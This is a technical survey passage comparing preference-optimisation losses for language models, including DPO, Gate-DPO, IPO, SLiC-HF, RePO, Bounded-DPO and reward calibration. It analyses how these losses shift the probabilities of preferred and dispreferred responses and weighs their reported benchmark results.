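In the basic version, s is the geometric mean of the probabilities the policy assigns to the dispreferred response's tokens, τ is 0.10 and α is 50. The gate g is about 0.99 when s is 0.2, 0.5 when s is 0.1, and 0.08 when s is 0.05. A stop-gradient prevents gradients from flowing through the gate, so training can't lower the loss by adjusting it. The incentive ratio is 1/g, so it rises smoothly from about 1 as the dispreferred response becomes unlikely. Both incentives still share a sigmoid weight, so this is a modified coupled loss. The gate also shrinks the margin inside the sigmoid, which makes that weight fade more slowly.

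Unlike the dual-clip threshold, the gate averages over tokens, so length alone does not decide when it acts. It also depends on how unlikely the response is now rather than how far it has moved from the reference model. A dispreferred response that was very unlikely from the start therefore gets only a weak push from the beginning of training. The squeezing effect is strongest for such responses, and the dual-clip loss would push them down at full strength until their log-probability fell another 100 nats.

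On Pythia-410M, the changes in average log-probability were:

| Loss | Preferred response (nats) | Margin (nats) | Unrelated responses (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | +14.45 | −27.55 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.17 | +8.48 | −1.42 |

The preferred responses gained probability instead of losing it, and unrelated responses lost far less, but the margin grew by about 40% less. A second version, whose gate depends on the least likely tokens, gave similar results, with a preferred gain of 1.30. These effects match what the analysis of clipping predicts, though the experiment used a small model and 5,000 pairs. The results support the mechanism but not the particular thresholds that Chen, Yi and colleagues chose.

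Mouiche and Bahi also report a case where the threshold was too far away. In a variant with extra supervised fine-tuning, they lowered τ to 0.03 for all models without tuning it. On Pythia-410M, the gate then hardly acted, and the preferred responses lost 5.42 nats.

*SLIME* (2026) does more than stop changing a response's probability. It adds a separate term that raises the probability of the preferred response, and a penalty that grows when individual tokens of the dispreferred response become very unlikely. The penalty raises the probabilities of those tokens again. Its rationale is that dispreferred responses are often fluent and partly correct, so suppressing them too far can damage valid syntax or reasoning.

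Other evidence counts against the dual-clip loss's schedule, which applies both pushes early and drops the downward push on the dispreferred response late. In DPO, that downward push helps shape answers to unfamiliar prompts mainly late in training, when the dual-clip loss would be switching it off. Wang and colleagues did find that removing DPO's downward push early in training reduced win rates, which is consistent with keeping it at that stage. Removing the upward push late also reduced win rates.

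Wang and colleagues then tested the reverse schedule, which starts with more weight on the preferred responses and gradually shifts it to the dispreferred ones. Averaged over three seeds, models trained with this schedule had higher AlpacaEval win rates than models trained with ordinary DPO. These results do not refute the dual-clip loss, because the schedule depends only on how far training has progressed, while the dual-clip loss reacts to each response, and they did not test removing the downward push late in training. But the results suggest that the dual-clip loss's gains for the preferred response could come with worse performance on prompts unlike those in the training data.

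## What do limits placed elsewhere in the loss do?

The dual-clip loss limits the reward of each response, but other losses limit the margin or only one of the two responses. A limit on the margin stops the updates to both responses at the same time, so it curbs overtraining but doesn't separate them. A floor or an extra upward push on the preferred response can keep its probability from falling, but may also raise the dispreferred response's probability if their gradients overlap strongly. Bounding the dispreferred response's contribution to the loss has a similar effect to the dual-clip loss and gave the best results in one small set of experiments. In reinforcement learning methods, "clipping" means a different limit, on how fast token probabilities change.

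### Stopping at a set margin

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained summarisation models with the loss

L = max(0, δ − z_w + z_l) − λ log π(y_ref|x)

The first term is a hinge. It falls in a straight line as the gap between the two log-probabilities grows, and reaches zero when the gap is δ, which they set to 1 nat. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning on a response y_ref, either an example answer from the SFT data or the best of several sampled answers. The hinge has the incentives

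d_w = d_l = 1 if z_w − z_l < δ, and 0 otherwise

In the running example, where |s_w|² is 4, |s_l|² is 9 and the overlap is 5, the hinge alone therefore moves both responses in the same proportions as DPO. The preferred response's log-probability falls by one nat for every three nats the gap grows. If the gap has to grow by 1 nat, the preferred response loses a third of a nat and then stays there, because the hinge's gradient is zero once the gap is large enough.

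SLiC-HF compares raw log-probabilities without a reference model, so how far the gap must grow depends on where it starts. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a preferred response of 200 tokens has a log-probability of −139, and a dispreferred response of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −69. The gap then has to grow by about 70 nats, which at the example's rate would lower the preferred response's log-probability by 23 nats. If the lengths were reversed, the hinge loss would be zero from the start.

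Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, avoided this by dividing each log-probability by the response's length. For a pair, their loss is

L = max(0, z_l/|y_l| − z_w/|y_w|) − log π(y_best|x)

where |y| is the number of tokens and y_best is the highest-rated response to the prompt. The hinge requires no gap, so it switches off as soon as the pair is in the right order. If y_w is the best response, the second term adds 1 to d_w at all times. For two wrongly ranked responses of 100 tokens each, d_w is then 1.01 and d_l is 0.01, so the loss as written is mostly fine-tuning.

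When Yuan, Zeng and colleagues compared losses on TL;DR, both SLiC-HF and RRHF raised the preferred summaries' log-probability. The fine-tuning terms explain this.

The hinge still matters for quality. In an RRHF run that started from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, removing the hinge lowered the average score from a reward model from −1.03 to −1.14. The untrained model scored −1.18. Three runs of a similar configuration differed by at most 0.04, so the drop is probably not noise. Zhao and colleagues found a larger effect with a 770-million-parameter model. They measured how often a ranking model preferred its summaries to the human-written ones in the dataset:

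| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 45.0% |
| Further fine-tuning on preferred summaries | 51.7% |
| Further fine-tuning on the best of eight samples | 65.4% |
| SLiC-HF on the human preference pairs | 82.9% |
| SLiC-HF on pairs of the model's own samples | 86.2% |

The same ranking model chose the best samples and labelled the pairs in the last row, which favours those methods. However, human raters also chose the SLiC-HF summary as the best of four for 73 of 100 posts. When the model was trained directly on the human preference pairs, its summaries kept getting longer while the loss fell as expected, so reaching the required gap evidently did not control the model's behaviour outside the pair. Zhao and colleagues suspect that text written by other models was responsible, and they had to pick an earlier checkpoint.

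### Filtering out well-separated pairs

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, removed the fine-tuning term, which makes the effect of the hinge easier to see. With M for the gap between the average log-probabilities per token, their loss is

L = max(0, γ − M), where M = z_w/|y_w| − z_l/|y_l|

RePO's incentives are 1/|y_w| and 1/|y_l| while the gap M is below γ, and zero once M is above it. SimPO uses the same gap inside a sigmoid. As SimPO's β grows, the sigmoid weight approaches 1 below γ and 0 above it, so RePO is the limiting case of SimPO, apart from an overall scale.

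The switch determines which pairs contribute to training. In a run with γ at 0.4, the share of pairs that no longer contributed rose from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400. Raising γ let more pairs contribute and kept widening the average gap, but win rates first rose and then fell, so a wider gap is not always better. Starting with a high γ and lowering it during training worked better than a fixed value.

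The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which correct for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. Wu and colleagues tuned each method separately.

| Loss | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B, better reward model for labels | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 19.0% | 24.0% | 48.7% |
| DPO | 40.2% | 20.3% | 48.2% | 70.4% |
| SLiC-HF | 26.9% | 24.1% | 33.9% | 65.1% |
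| IPO | 35.9% | 22.3% | 40.6% | 62.6% |
| CPO | 29.6% | 26.2% | 36.5% | 56.4% |
| SimPO | 43.8% | 30.2% | 55.6% | 72.4% |
| RePO | 46.7% | 30.4% | 57.7% | 73.6% |

RePO differs from DPO in several ways, so this comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the hinge. A better test kept DPO's reward and replaced only the sigmoid loss with a hinge. The win rate rose from 48.2% to 50.3% on Llama-3-8B with the better labels and from 70.4% to 73.8% on Gemma-2-9B. This supports the claim that DPO overtrains on pairs it already separates well. But the incentive ratio in that test is still exactly 1, so the gain cannot come from treating the two responses differently.

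### A fixed target for the margin

A hinge lets the margin drift past its limit. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) pulls it back. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed it partly because DPO's loss has no lowest point. If one response always wins, −log σ(r_w − r_l) keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of β. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts, they warned that DPO could drift towards a policy that always gives the same answer. IPO instead uses a squared error:

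L = (h − 1/(2β))², where h = (r_w − r_l)/β

Here h is the margin in nats. The incentives are

d_w = d_l = 2 × (1/(2β) − h)

With β = 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5 nats. Both incentives start at 10, reach zero at the target and turn negative beyond it. In the running example, reaching the target lowers the preferred response's log-probability by 1.7 nats and the dispreferred one's by 6.7. If training on other pairs then pushes the margin to 8 nats, IPO brings it back to 5 by raising the preferred response by 1 nat and the dispreferred one by 4. The preferred response stops recovering once the margin is back at the target.

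*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) states that IPO controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, but not how far either probability moves from the reference model.

Using one target for every pair has other drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this pushes too hard on pairs where the true difference in quality is small and too weakly on pairs where it is large. The target is also relative to the reference model, so if that model gives the dispreferred response a log-probability 8 nats higher than the preferred one, a policy that meets the 5-nat target still favours the dispreferred response by 3 nats. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that zero loss guarantees a wrong ranking whenever the reference model favours the dispreferred response by more than the target.

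Implementations of IPO often use per-token averages. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues note that the preference-training library TRL does this, and that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues later reported better results with averages. The same β then sets a much larger total target, because 5 nats per token amounts to 500 nats when both responses have 100 tokens. On TL;DR, the average log-probabilities of both responses fell under IPO, as they did under SimPO.

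### A floor under the preferred response

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty that acts only when the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model:

L = −log σ( r_w − r_l − λ max(0, −r_w) )

Above the reference level the penalty is zero and the loss is DPO. Below it, each unit of r_w counts 1 + λ times, so

d_w/d_l = 1 if r_w > 0, and 1 + λ if r_w < 0

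With λ = 5, the value that Pal and colleagues used, the ratio jumps from 1 to 6. In the running example, the disentanglement band (the range of ratios that raise the preferred response and lower the dispreferred one) runs from 1.25 to 1.8, so neither value lies inside it. With η times d_l at 0.01, the changes per step are:

| State | Preferred response (nats) | Dispreferred response (nats) |
|---|---|---|
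| Above the reference level | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Below the reference level | +0.19 | +0.21 |

The preferred response's log-probability falls until it crosses the reference level, jumps back above it in one step, then falls again for about nineteen steps. It has no net change over the cycle, while the dispreferred response's log-probability falls by an average of 0.0275 nats per step. The average ratio is 1.25, the lower limit of the band. The dual-clip loss instead settles at the upper limit, where the preferred response's log-probability rises and the dispreferred response's stays constant.

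In a toy experiment in *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues trained a small network on four prompts with four possible responses each. DPO-Positive kept the preferred responses' probabilities from falling but hardly raised them, and in one case the probability ended almost exactly at its reference level. Some of the probability taken from dispreferred responses went to responses that were not in the data. DPO-Positive's penalty cannot prevent this, because the loss still approaches zero as the dispreferred response's probability approaches zero, even when the preferred response gains nothing.

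### A constant push on the preferred response

A simpler remedy is to add the fine-tuning loss on the preferred response to DPO, as the developers of Nemotron-4 340B did:

L = L_DPO − α z_w

This leaves d_l unchanged and adds α to d_w, so the incentive ratio is

d_w/d_l = 1 + α / (β σ(r_l − r_w))

The denominator is DPO's shared weight, which shrinks as the margin grows, so with a constant α the ratio rises throughout training. The table shows the effect in the running example, with β = 0.1 and a step size chosen so that DPO's first step matches the earlier tables. Each cell gives the change in log-probability, in nats, for the preferred response and then the dispreferred one.

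| Margin | DPO | α = 0.02 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.010, −0.040 | +0.006, −0.020 | +0.79, +0.96 |
| 1 | −0.005, −0.022 | +0.011, −0.002 | +0.79, +0.98 |
| 2 | −0.002, −0.010 | +0.014, +0.010 | +0.80, +0.99 |
| 5 | −0.0001, −0.0005 | +0.016, +0.019 | +0.80, +1.00 |

At the start, the preferred response becomes more likely if α is above 0.0125, and the dispreferred one does too if α is above 0.04. With an α of 0.02, the preferred response therefore rises at first while the dispreferred one falls. By a margin of 2 both are rising, and at a margin of about 2.6 they rise at the same rate, so the margin stops growing. With α = 1, a common setting, the added push is 20 times as strong as DPO's at the start, and the margin shrinks from the first step.

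Real gradients change during training. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen 0.5B for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback with α = 1, and the preferred responses approached a probability of 100% while the dispreferred ones approached zero. As the model memorises a response, that response's gradient shrinks, which weakens the upward pull on the other response. The combined loss avoided displacement, but the model still drifted almost as far from the reference model as it did with DPO. They conclude that a small α fails to correct DPO and a large one turns training into fine-tuning. CPO has the same structure but no reference model. Wu and colleagues found that its outputs were about 50% longer than those of competing methods, which may have helped its Arena-Hard score because that score does not correct for length.

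Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uni-DPO*, apply the extra push selectively. Their term is

−λ z_w/|y_w|, if the policy gives y_w less probability than the reference model does and y_w scores at least 3.2

The score comes from human ratings, a strong language model or a reward model. Requiring a minimum score stops the loss from raising the probability of a response just because its alternative was worse, although a fixed score only roughly approximates each prompt's threshold, β log Z(x).

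The measured benefit is small. The term has a weight of only 0.001, and Peng and colleagues' method also reweights pairs by quality and difficulty. Removing the term changed the results as follows:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | IFEval, strict | SedarEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B Base | 23.8 → 22.4 | 23.9 → 23.3 | 38.1 → 40.7 | 38.5 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 47.2 → 46.2 | 37.3 → 37.6 | 61.2 → 58.6 | 46.3 → 44.5 |

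Peng and colleagues call the term essential and report that models without it do poorly on all benchmarks. But in their results, removing it lowers most measures by one or two points and improves two.

### A bound on the dispreferred response

Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded-DPO, leaves the preferred response's term alone. It replaces the policy's probability for the dispreferred response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's:

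L = −log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_mix(y_l|x)) − β log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

π_mix(y_l|x) = λ π_θ(y_l|x) + (1 − λ) π_ref(y_l|x)

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the loss is DPO, and at 0 the dispreferred response has no effect. The mixture cannot drop below (1 − λ) times the reference model's probability, however far the policy's probability falls. The dispreferred response can therefore add at most −β log(1 − λ) to the margin, whereas in DPO its contribution has no limit. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the maximum is 0.069, so reaching a margin of 1 requires the preferred response's log-probability to rise at least 9.3 nats above its value under the reference model.

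Cho and colleagues explain the method through the derivative of the loss with respect to the dispreferred response's probability, which stays finite under Bounded-DPO. Since DPO's push on the parameters was never infinite either, the incentives show more clearly what changes. Let q be the policy's probability for the dispreferred response divided by the reference model's. Then

d_w/d_l = 1 + (1 − λ)/(λq)

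As the dispreferred response becomes less likely, q shrinks and the mixture consists almost entirely of the reference model's fixed probability. Lowering the policy's share further barely changes the loss, so d_l fades while d_w does not. For λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1:

| Change in dispreferred response (nats) | Contribution to the margin, DPO | Contribution to the margin, Bounded-DPO | Incentive ratio, Bounded-DPO |
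|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 0.038 | 3.7 |
| −5 | 0.5 | 0.069 | 149 |
| −10 | 1.0 | 0.069 | about 22,000 |

The push is almost gone after 5 nats, whereas the dual-clip loss with its published settings keeps pushing at full strength for 100 nats. Gate-DPO also weakens the push, but according to how unlikely the response is in absolute terms.

In the running example, Bounded-DPO starts with a ratio of 2, just above the band, so both responses gain probability. As the dispreferred response rises, the ratio falls, reaching 1.8 when that response is 0.22 nats above its reference level. The dispreferred response then stays at that level while the preferred response continues to rise. With a λ of 0.9, the dispreferred response would instead settle 2 nats below its reference level. Bounded-DPO behaves like a smooth version of the dual-clip loss with a much closer threshold, although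 a single sigmoid still scales both incentives. Like the dual-clip loss, it does little to suppress the dispreferred response in pairs with a large overlap.

The bound also limits how far the preferred response's probability can fall. If the loss on a pair is no higher than at the start, the ratio π_θ(y_w|x)/π_mix(y_l|x) has not fallen. The denominator is always at least 1 − λ times its starting value, so the preferred response's probability must be too. With λ = 0.5, that probability can fall by at most half, or 0.69 nats. The proof is for a single pair whose loss never rises, but in ordinary training a pair's loss can rise while the average falls.

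Cho and colleagues also prove that the loss on a single pair is lowest when the preferred response has probability 1. They present this as an advantage over DPO, which has many minima. But it also means that nothing in the loss stops training from pushing that probability all the way to 1, whereas the RLHF objective would leave some probability on other good answers.

Their experiments compared four losses on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The last column comes from the 100-epoch runs on 1% of UltraFeedback.

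| Loss | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B | KL from reference model after 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 | 372 |
| DPO with added likelihood, α = 1 | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 | 347 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 | 240 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 | 177 |

Bounded-DPO came first in every column. In the long runs, both it and DPO-Positive raised the probability of preferred responses and lowered that of dispreferred ones, but Bounded-DPO stayed closest to the reference model. When asked to solve X² + 3 = 12, the overtrained DPO model repeated one equation endlessly, and the model with the likelihood term produced a string of meaningless fractions. DPO-Positive's model answered 0.8. The Bounded-DPO model found 3 and −3, although one of its intermediate steps was wrong.

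The benchmark gains are less certain than the differences in drift. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once and reported the best combination of learning rate and number of epochs for each loss. IFEval has 541 prompts, so sampling error on a prompt-level score is roughly 2 points, about as large as Bounded-DPO's lead over DPO. However, Bounded-DPO beat DPO on both benchmarks at every value of λ they tried, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

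### Clipping in reinforcement learning

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in classic RLHF, made clipping a familiar term, but it clips a different quantity. The model first samples responses, and each token receives an advantage A, an estimate of how much better it turned out than expected. PPO then maximises

min( R × A, clip(R, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

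Here R is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the sampling policy, the recent copy of the model that wrote the response. With the usual ε of 0.2, the loss stops raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once it is 20% higher than it was at sampling, and stops lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage once it is 20% lower.

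In PPO, developers replace the sampling policy with the current policy after each round of updates, which resets R to 1. If a token's probability rose 20% in every round, it would be about 95 times as high after 25 rounds. PPO's clip therefore limits how much probabilities change per round, while the thresholds in the dual-clip preference loss limit the change in a whole response's probability over all of training.

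PPO's clip doesn't limit the update when a token has a negative advantage but has become much more likely since sampling. R × A is then a large negative number and can dominate the update. In 2020, in work on agents for a video game, Ye and colleagues added a second bound, called the "dual clip", which stops the downward push on these tokens once R exceeds a constant above 1. The dual-clip preference loss instead stops the downward push on responses that have become much less likely.

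*DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, sets the lower and upper clipping bounds separately, at 0.2 and 0.28, which is why its full name includes "decoupled clip". With a single ε of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. The higher upper bound lets unlikely tokens rise further and kept the model's answers more varied. The developers did not widen the lower bound because that would let training push tokens towards zero probability, reducing the variety of the samples. Adding the higher upper bound raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 36% to 38%, and all of the system's changes together raised it from 30% to 50%.

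## Can the two gradients be rebalanced while keeping the pairwise loss?

Several training methods keep a pairwise loss but multiply the two response gradients by different numbers. This usually slows or stops the fall in the preferred response's probability, but the margin also tends to grow more slowly. There is much less evidence that the resulting models write better answers. The largest reported benchmark gain was measured against a run that had apparently broken down, and the runs with the most desirable probability curves did not always score highest.

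### Choosing the ratio from the gradient lengths

The incentive ratios that raise the preferred response and lower the dispreferred one form a range centred on |s_l|/|s_w|. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues proposed reaching that centre by dividing each response gradient by its own length. The DPO step then becomes

−∇L = β σ(r_l − r_w) × (s_w/|s_w| − s_l/|s_l|)

They call this Normalized Preference Optimization and present it as a potential design. It gives the gradients of the preferred and dispreferred responses the same length in every pair, so a pair whose gradients were long no longer moves the model further than a pair whose gradients were short. The developer has to readjust the learning rate.

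Reward calibration, the method that Chen, Wu and colleagues built on the same target, works with any loss that depends on the two log-probabilities. Before computing the loss, it replaces them with

z_w′ = a z_w + (1 − a) sg(z_w)

z_l′ = z_l/a + (1 − 1/a) sg(z_l)

Here sg is the stop-gradient. The two parts of z_w′ add up to z_w, which leaves the value of the loss unchanged. Its gradient is a × s_w, because the second part contributes nothing. In the same way, the gradient of z_l′ is s_l/a. Together these changes multiply the incentive ratio by a², so the ratio reaches its target if

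a² = (|s_l|/|s_w|) / (d_w/d_l)

In the running example, the response gradients have lengths 2 and 3 and an overlap of 5. DPO's ratio is 1 and the target is 1.5, so a is √1.5, or 1.22. If only the preferred response's incentive changed, a ratio of 1.5 would raise the preferred response's log-probability by 0.010 nats per step and lower the dispreferred one's by 0.015. Reward calibration instead raises the preferred response's incentive by 22% and lowers the dispreferred one's by 18%, so the log-probabilities change by +0.008 and −0.012 nats. The margin grows by 0.020 nats, compared with 0.030 under DPO.

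At the target ratio, the two pushes have equal length. If k is that length multiplied by the step size, and ρ is the cosine between the response gradients, then

Δz_w ≈ k|s_w|(1 − ρ) and Δz_l ≈ −k|s_l|(1 − ρ)

Neither change can have the wrong sign, so a small step on one pair cannot shrink its margin, which is also true of DPO. But both changes approach zero as the gradients align. With the same lengths and a cosine of 0.99, the margin would grow by 0.001 nats per step, compared with 0.011 under DPO. When the gradients are nearly parallel, calibration prevents displacement mainly by barely training on the pair.

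### Estimating the ratio during training

Measuring the full length of each response gradient requires a separate backward pass through the model for each response. Chen, Wu and colleagues avoid most of this computation by measuring gradients only near the model's output. When they fine-tune all parameters, they measure only the final layer's gradients. They train their larger models with QLoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices called adapters, and measure gradients only for the last adapters. On Mistral-7B, the band they calculated this way closely matched the one calculated from all trainable parameters, both for DPO and for a decoupled loss. The extra measurements lengthened training by about 3% on Mistral-7B and 18% on Pythia-410M, which they fine-tuned in full.

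Lengths measured on one small batch are noisy, so they keep running averages of the logarithms of d_w, d_l, |s_w| and |s_l|:

new average = m × old average + (1 − m) × log(latest value)

Averaging logarithms gives a geometric mean, which a single extreme pair affects less than it would an arithmetic mean. The momentum m determines how many past updates the average covers, roughly ten at 0.9 and a thousand at 0.999. The method then limits the correction so that the resulting ratio stays inside the band for the current batch.

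With averaging, the target ratio suits a typical recent pair, not necessarily the pair being trained on. This seems to matter little. On Pythia-2.8B, calibrated DPO had an average benchmark score between 28.4 and 29.0 for every momentum tested from 0.5 to 0.999, against 26.9 without calibration. A slowly changing correction worked as well as a fast one, so most of the benefit may come from a general shift in the balance between the two responses. However, the limit still changed with each batch, so this experiment does not show that a constant ratio would work equally well.

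### Calibration and benchmark scores

Chen, Wu and colleagues trained three models for one epoch on UltraFeedback, with and without calibration. The table gives average scores for both cases. For Pythia-2.8B the average covers four tests of knowledge and reasoning, and for the larger models it also covers two mathematics tests. TI-DPO is a version of DPO that weights tokens by their estimated importance. DIL and DDRO are decoupled losses.

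| Loss | Pythia-2.8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.91 → 28.77 | 24.26 → 36.44 | 44.80 → 45.28 |
| SimPO | 26.54 → 28.84 | 36.36 → 36.37 | 45.52 → 45.78 |
| TI-DPO | 27.13 → 28.44 | 36.20 → 36.20 | 45.07 → 45.18 |
| CPO | 29.17 → 29.53 | 35.86 → 36.25 | 45.30 → 45.31 |
| DIL, BCE version | 28.30 → 28.72 | 36.39 → 36.34 | 43.72 → 45.05 |
| DIL, LSIF version | 27.36 → 28.78 | 36.23 → 36.38 | 45.12 → 45.35 |
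| DDRO | 29.63 → 28.28 | 16.53 → 36.34 | 45.25 → 45.20 |

The 12-point gain for DPO on Mistral-7B is weak evidence of how calibration affects ordinary DPO. Without calibration, that run did no better than guessing on two tests. It scored 11.66% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, and 22.70% on ARC, where most have four. The uncalibrated DDRO run had the same scores on both tests, and on a third, BBH. Yet the DPO run solved 37.60% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, about as many as the runs that trained normally, while the DDRO run solved none. This difference is hard to explain if the other scores matched because both models had failed numerically and gave the same default answers. An error in the evaluation may therefore have contributed to DPO's low average.

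The gap also nearly disappeared after two epochs, when DPO averaged 36.84 without calibration and 36.93 with it. A baseline that appears to be the model before preference training averaged 36.13, so even the calibrated one-epoch run improved on it by only 0.3 points.

Apart from the two failed runs, every one-epoch Mistral-7B result is within about 0.3 points of that baseline. This may be because training changed Mistral-7B too little for any loss to show an advantage. Its learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁷, over 300 times lower than Pythia-2.8B's, although both models used QLoRA.

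On Qwen2.5-7B, calibration improved DPO's average score by 0.48 points. The standard errors of the individual tests imply an uncertainty of roughly 0.8 points in each average. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because both versions answered the same questions. A decoupled loss had the largest gain, 1.33 points.

The results on Pythia-2.8B are more convincing. DPO, IPO, SimPO and TI-DPO each gained between 1.3 and 2.3 points, though Chen, Wu and colleagues tested IPO only on this larger Pythia model. On open-ended answers from AlpacaEval 2, calibrated DPO had a win rate of 70.56% against its baseline with DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge, and nearly the same with GPT-4-Turbo. The win rate was 51.43% for the BCE version of DIL, which already kept the two responses apart. This is the best evidence that rebalancing improves answers when the original loss makes both responses less likely,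 though it comes from a small model.

Yet the Pythia-2.8B scores do not follow the likelihood curves closely. The two highest-scoring uncalibrated runs used DDRO, whose incentive ratio was visibly outside the band, and CPO, which tended to raise the likelihood of both responses. Calibration generally brought the ratio back into the band, but DDRO's average score fell by 1.35 points. Keeping the preferred response likely and the dispreferred one unlikely was therefore not necessary for a good score, and it did not guarantee a better one.

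### Weakening only the dispreferred response's push

A simpler approach leaves the preferred response's reward alone and multiplies the dispreferred response's reward by a factor f:

L = −log σ(r_w − f × r_l)

If training treats f as a constant, the incentive ratio is 1/f. The table shows the effect of different values of f in the running example, with the preferred response's incentive held at DPO's starting level.

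| Factor f | Incentive ratio | Preferred response (nats) | Dispreferred response (nats) | Margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 1 | −0.010 | −0.040 | +0.030 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0 | −0.022 | +0.022 |
| 0.67 | 1.5 | +0.007 | −0.010 | +0.017 |
| 0.56 | 1.8 | +0.012 | 0 | +0.012 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | +0.025 | +0.023 | +0.002 |
| 0 | no limit | +0.040 | +0.050 | −0.010 |

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, use one factor for all pairs, which can change during training. They show mathematically and in experiments that this raises the probability of the preferred response but reduces the margin, as in the table. They also report better results than DPO on MT-Bench and in their own win-rate comparison. However, when Mouiche and Bahi tried the method on Pythia-410M, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 10.60 nats, almost as much as the 11.90 under DPO. A factor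 close to 1 would produce this result, because in the example the preferred response rises only if the factor is below 0.8.

*Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) sets the factor from the gradients. It applies to diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise in many steps, so each image has a denoising error in place of a log-probability. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the errors for the preferred and dispreferred images. A step that lowers the first error and raises the second does not increase the preferred image's error, to first order, if

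f × (g_w·g_l) ≤ |g_w|²

When the inner product is zero or negative, the step already satisfies this condition and needs no correction. Otherwise, the largest safe factor is |g_w|²/(g_w·g_l). In the running example it is 0.8, which corresponds to the lower limit of the band. The method is thus meant only to keep the preferred image from getting worse, whereas reward calibration is meant to reach the centre of the band. The method's guarantee covers the training images' denoising error, so it does not imply that new images will look better.

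### Gating by the dispreferred response's probability

Gate-DPO replaces the fixed factor with its gate g, which closes as the dispreferred response becomes unlikely. The gate is half closed when s, the geometric mean of that response's token probabilities, is 0.10. In the running example, the ratio 1/g is inside the band when g is between 0.56 and 0.8, which corresponds to s between about 0.104 and 0.128. If s falls below this range, both responses gain probability until s rises again. As a result, s stays near 0.104 while the preferred response's probability keeps rising, much as it does under the dual-clip loss. The gate is not computed from the gradients, so it can settle at this balance only because it both affects the dispreferred response's probability and depends on it.

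The gate also slows the decline of the shared weight, and this second effect can be large. Suppose the preferred response's log-probability has not changed, the dispreferred one's has fallen by 20 nats, and β is 0.1. DPO's margin is then 2, and the incentives to raise the preferred response and to lower the dispreferred one are both 0.012. With a gate of 0.5, the margin inside the sigmoid is 1. The incentive to raise the preferred response is then 0.027, more than double DPO's, and the incentive to lower the dispreferred one is 0.013, almost the same as DPO's.

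In Mouiche and Bahi's training runs with Pythia-410M on the Anthropic-HH dialogue data, the average shared weight fell by 43.5% over the first 4,500 examples under DPO, but by only 24.8% with the gate. The weight also fell more slowly with the gate in six of seven other combinations of model and dataset. The exception was LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback, where it had barely fallen under DPO.

An alternative version sets s to the 10th percentile of the response's token probabilities and moves the midpoint of the gate from 0.10 to 0.005. With that midpoint, g cannot fall below 0.44, so the incentive ratio cannot exceed 2.3. In the original version, g can fall to 0.007 and the ratio can reach about 150. The two versions still gave similar results on Pythia-410M. The table also includes three other losses. Cal-DPO combines the DPO loss with a penalty that pulls each response's reward towards its own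 fixed target.

| Loss | Preferred response (nats) | Margin (nats) | Unrelated responses (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | +14.45 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | +14.81 | −25.07 |
| IPO | −0.95 | +8.48 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | +7.77 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, average token | +1.17 | +8.48 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, least likely tokens | +1.30 | +8.90 | −3.86 |

IPO is a useful comparison because its incentive ratio is always 1. It reached the same margin as the first version of Gate-DPO, and its preferred responses lost only about 1 nat. Most of the 13-nat difference between DPO and Gate-DPO may therefore come from stopping at a smaller margin, with only about 2 nats coming from treating the preferred and dispreferred responses differently. The gate has a clearer advantage on unrelated responses, which lost 1.4 nats under Gate-DPO and 7.8 under IPO.

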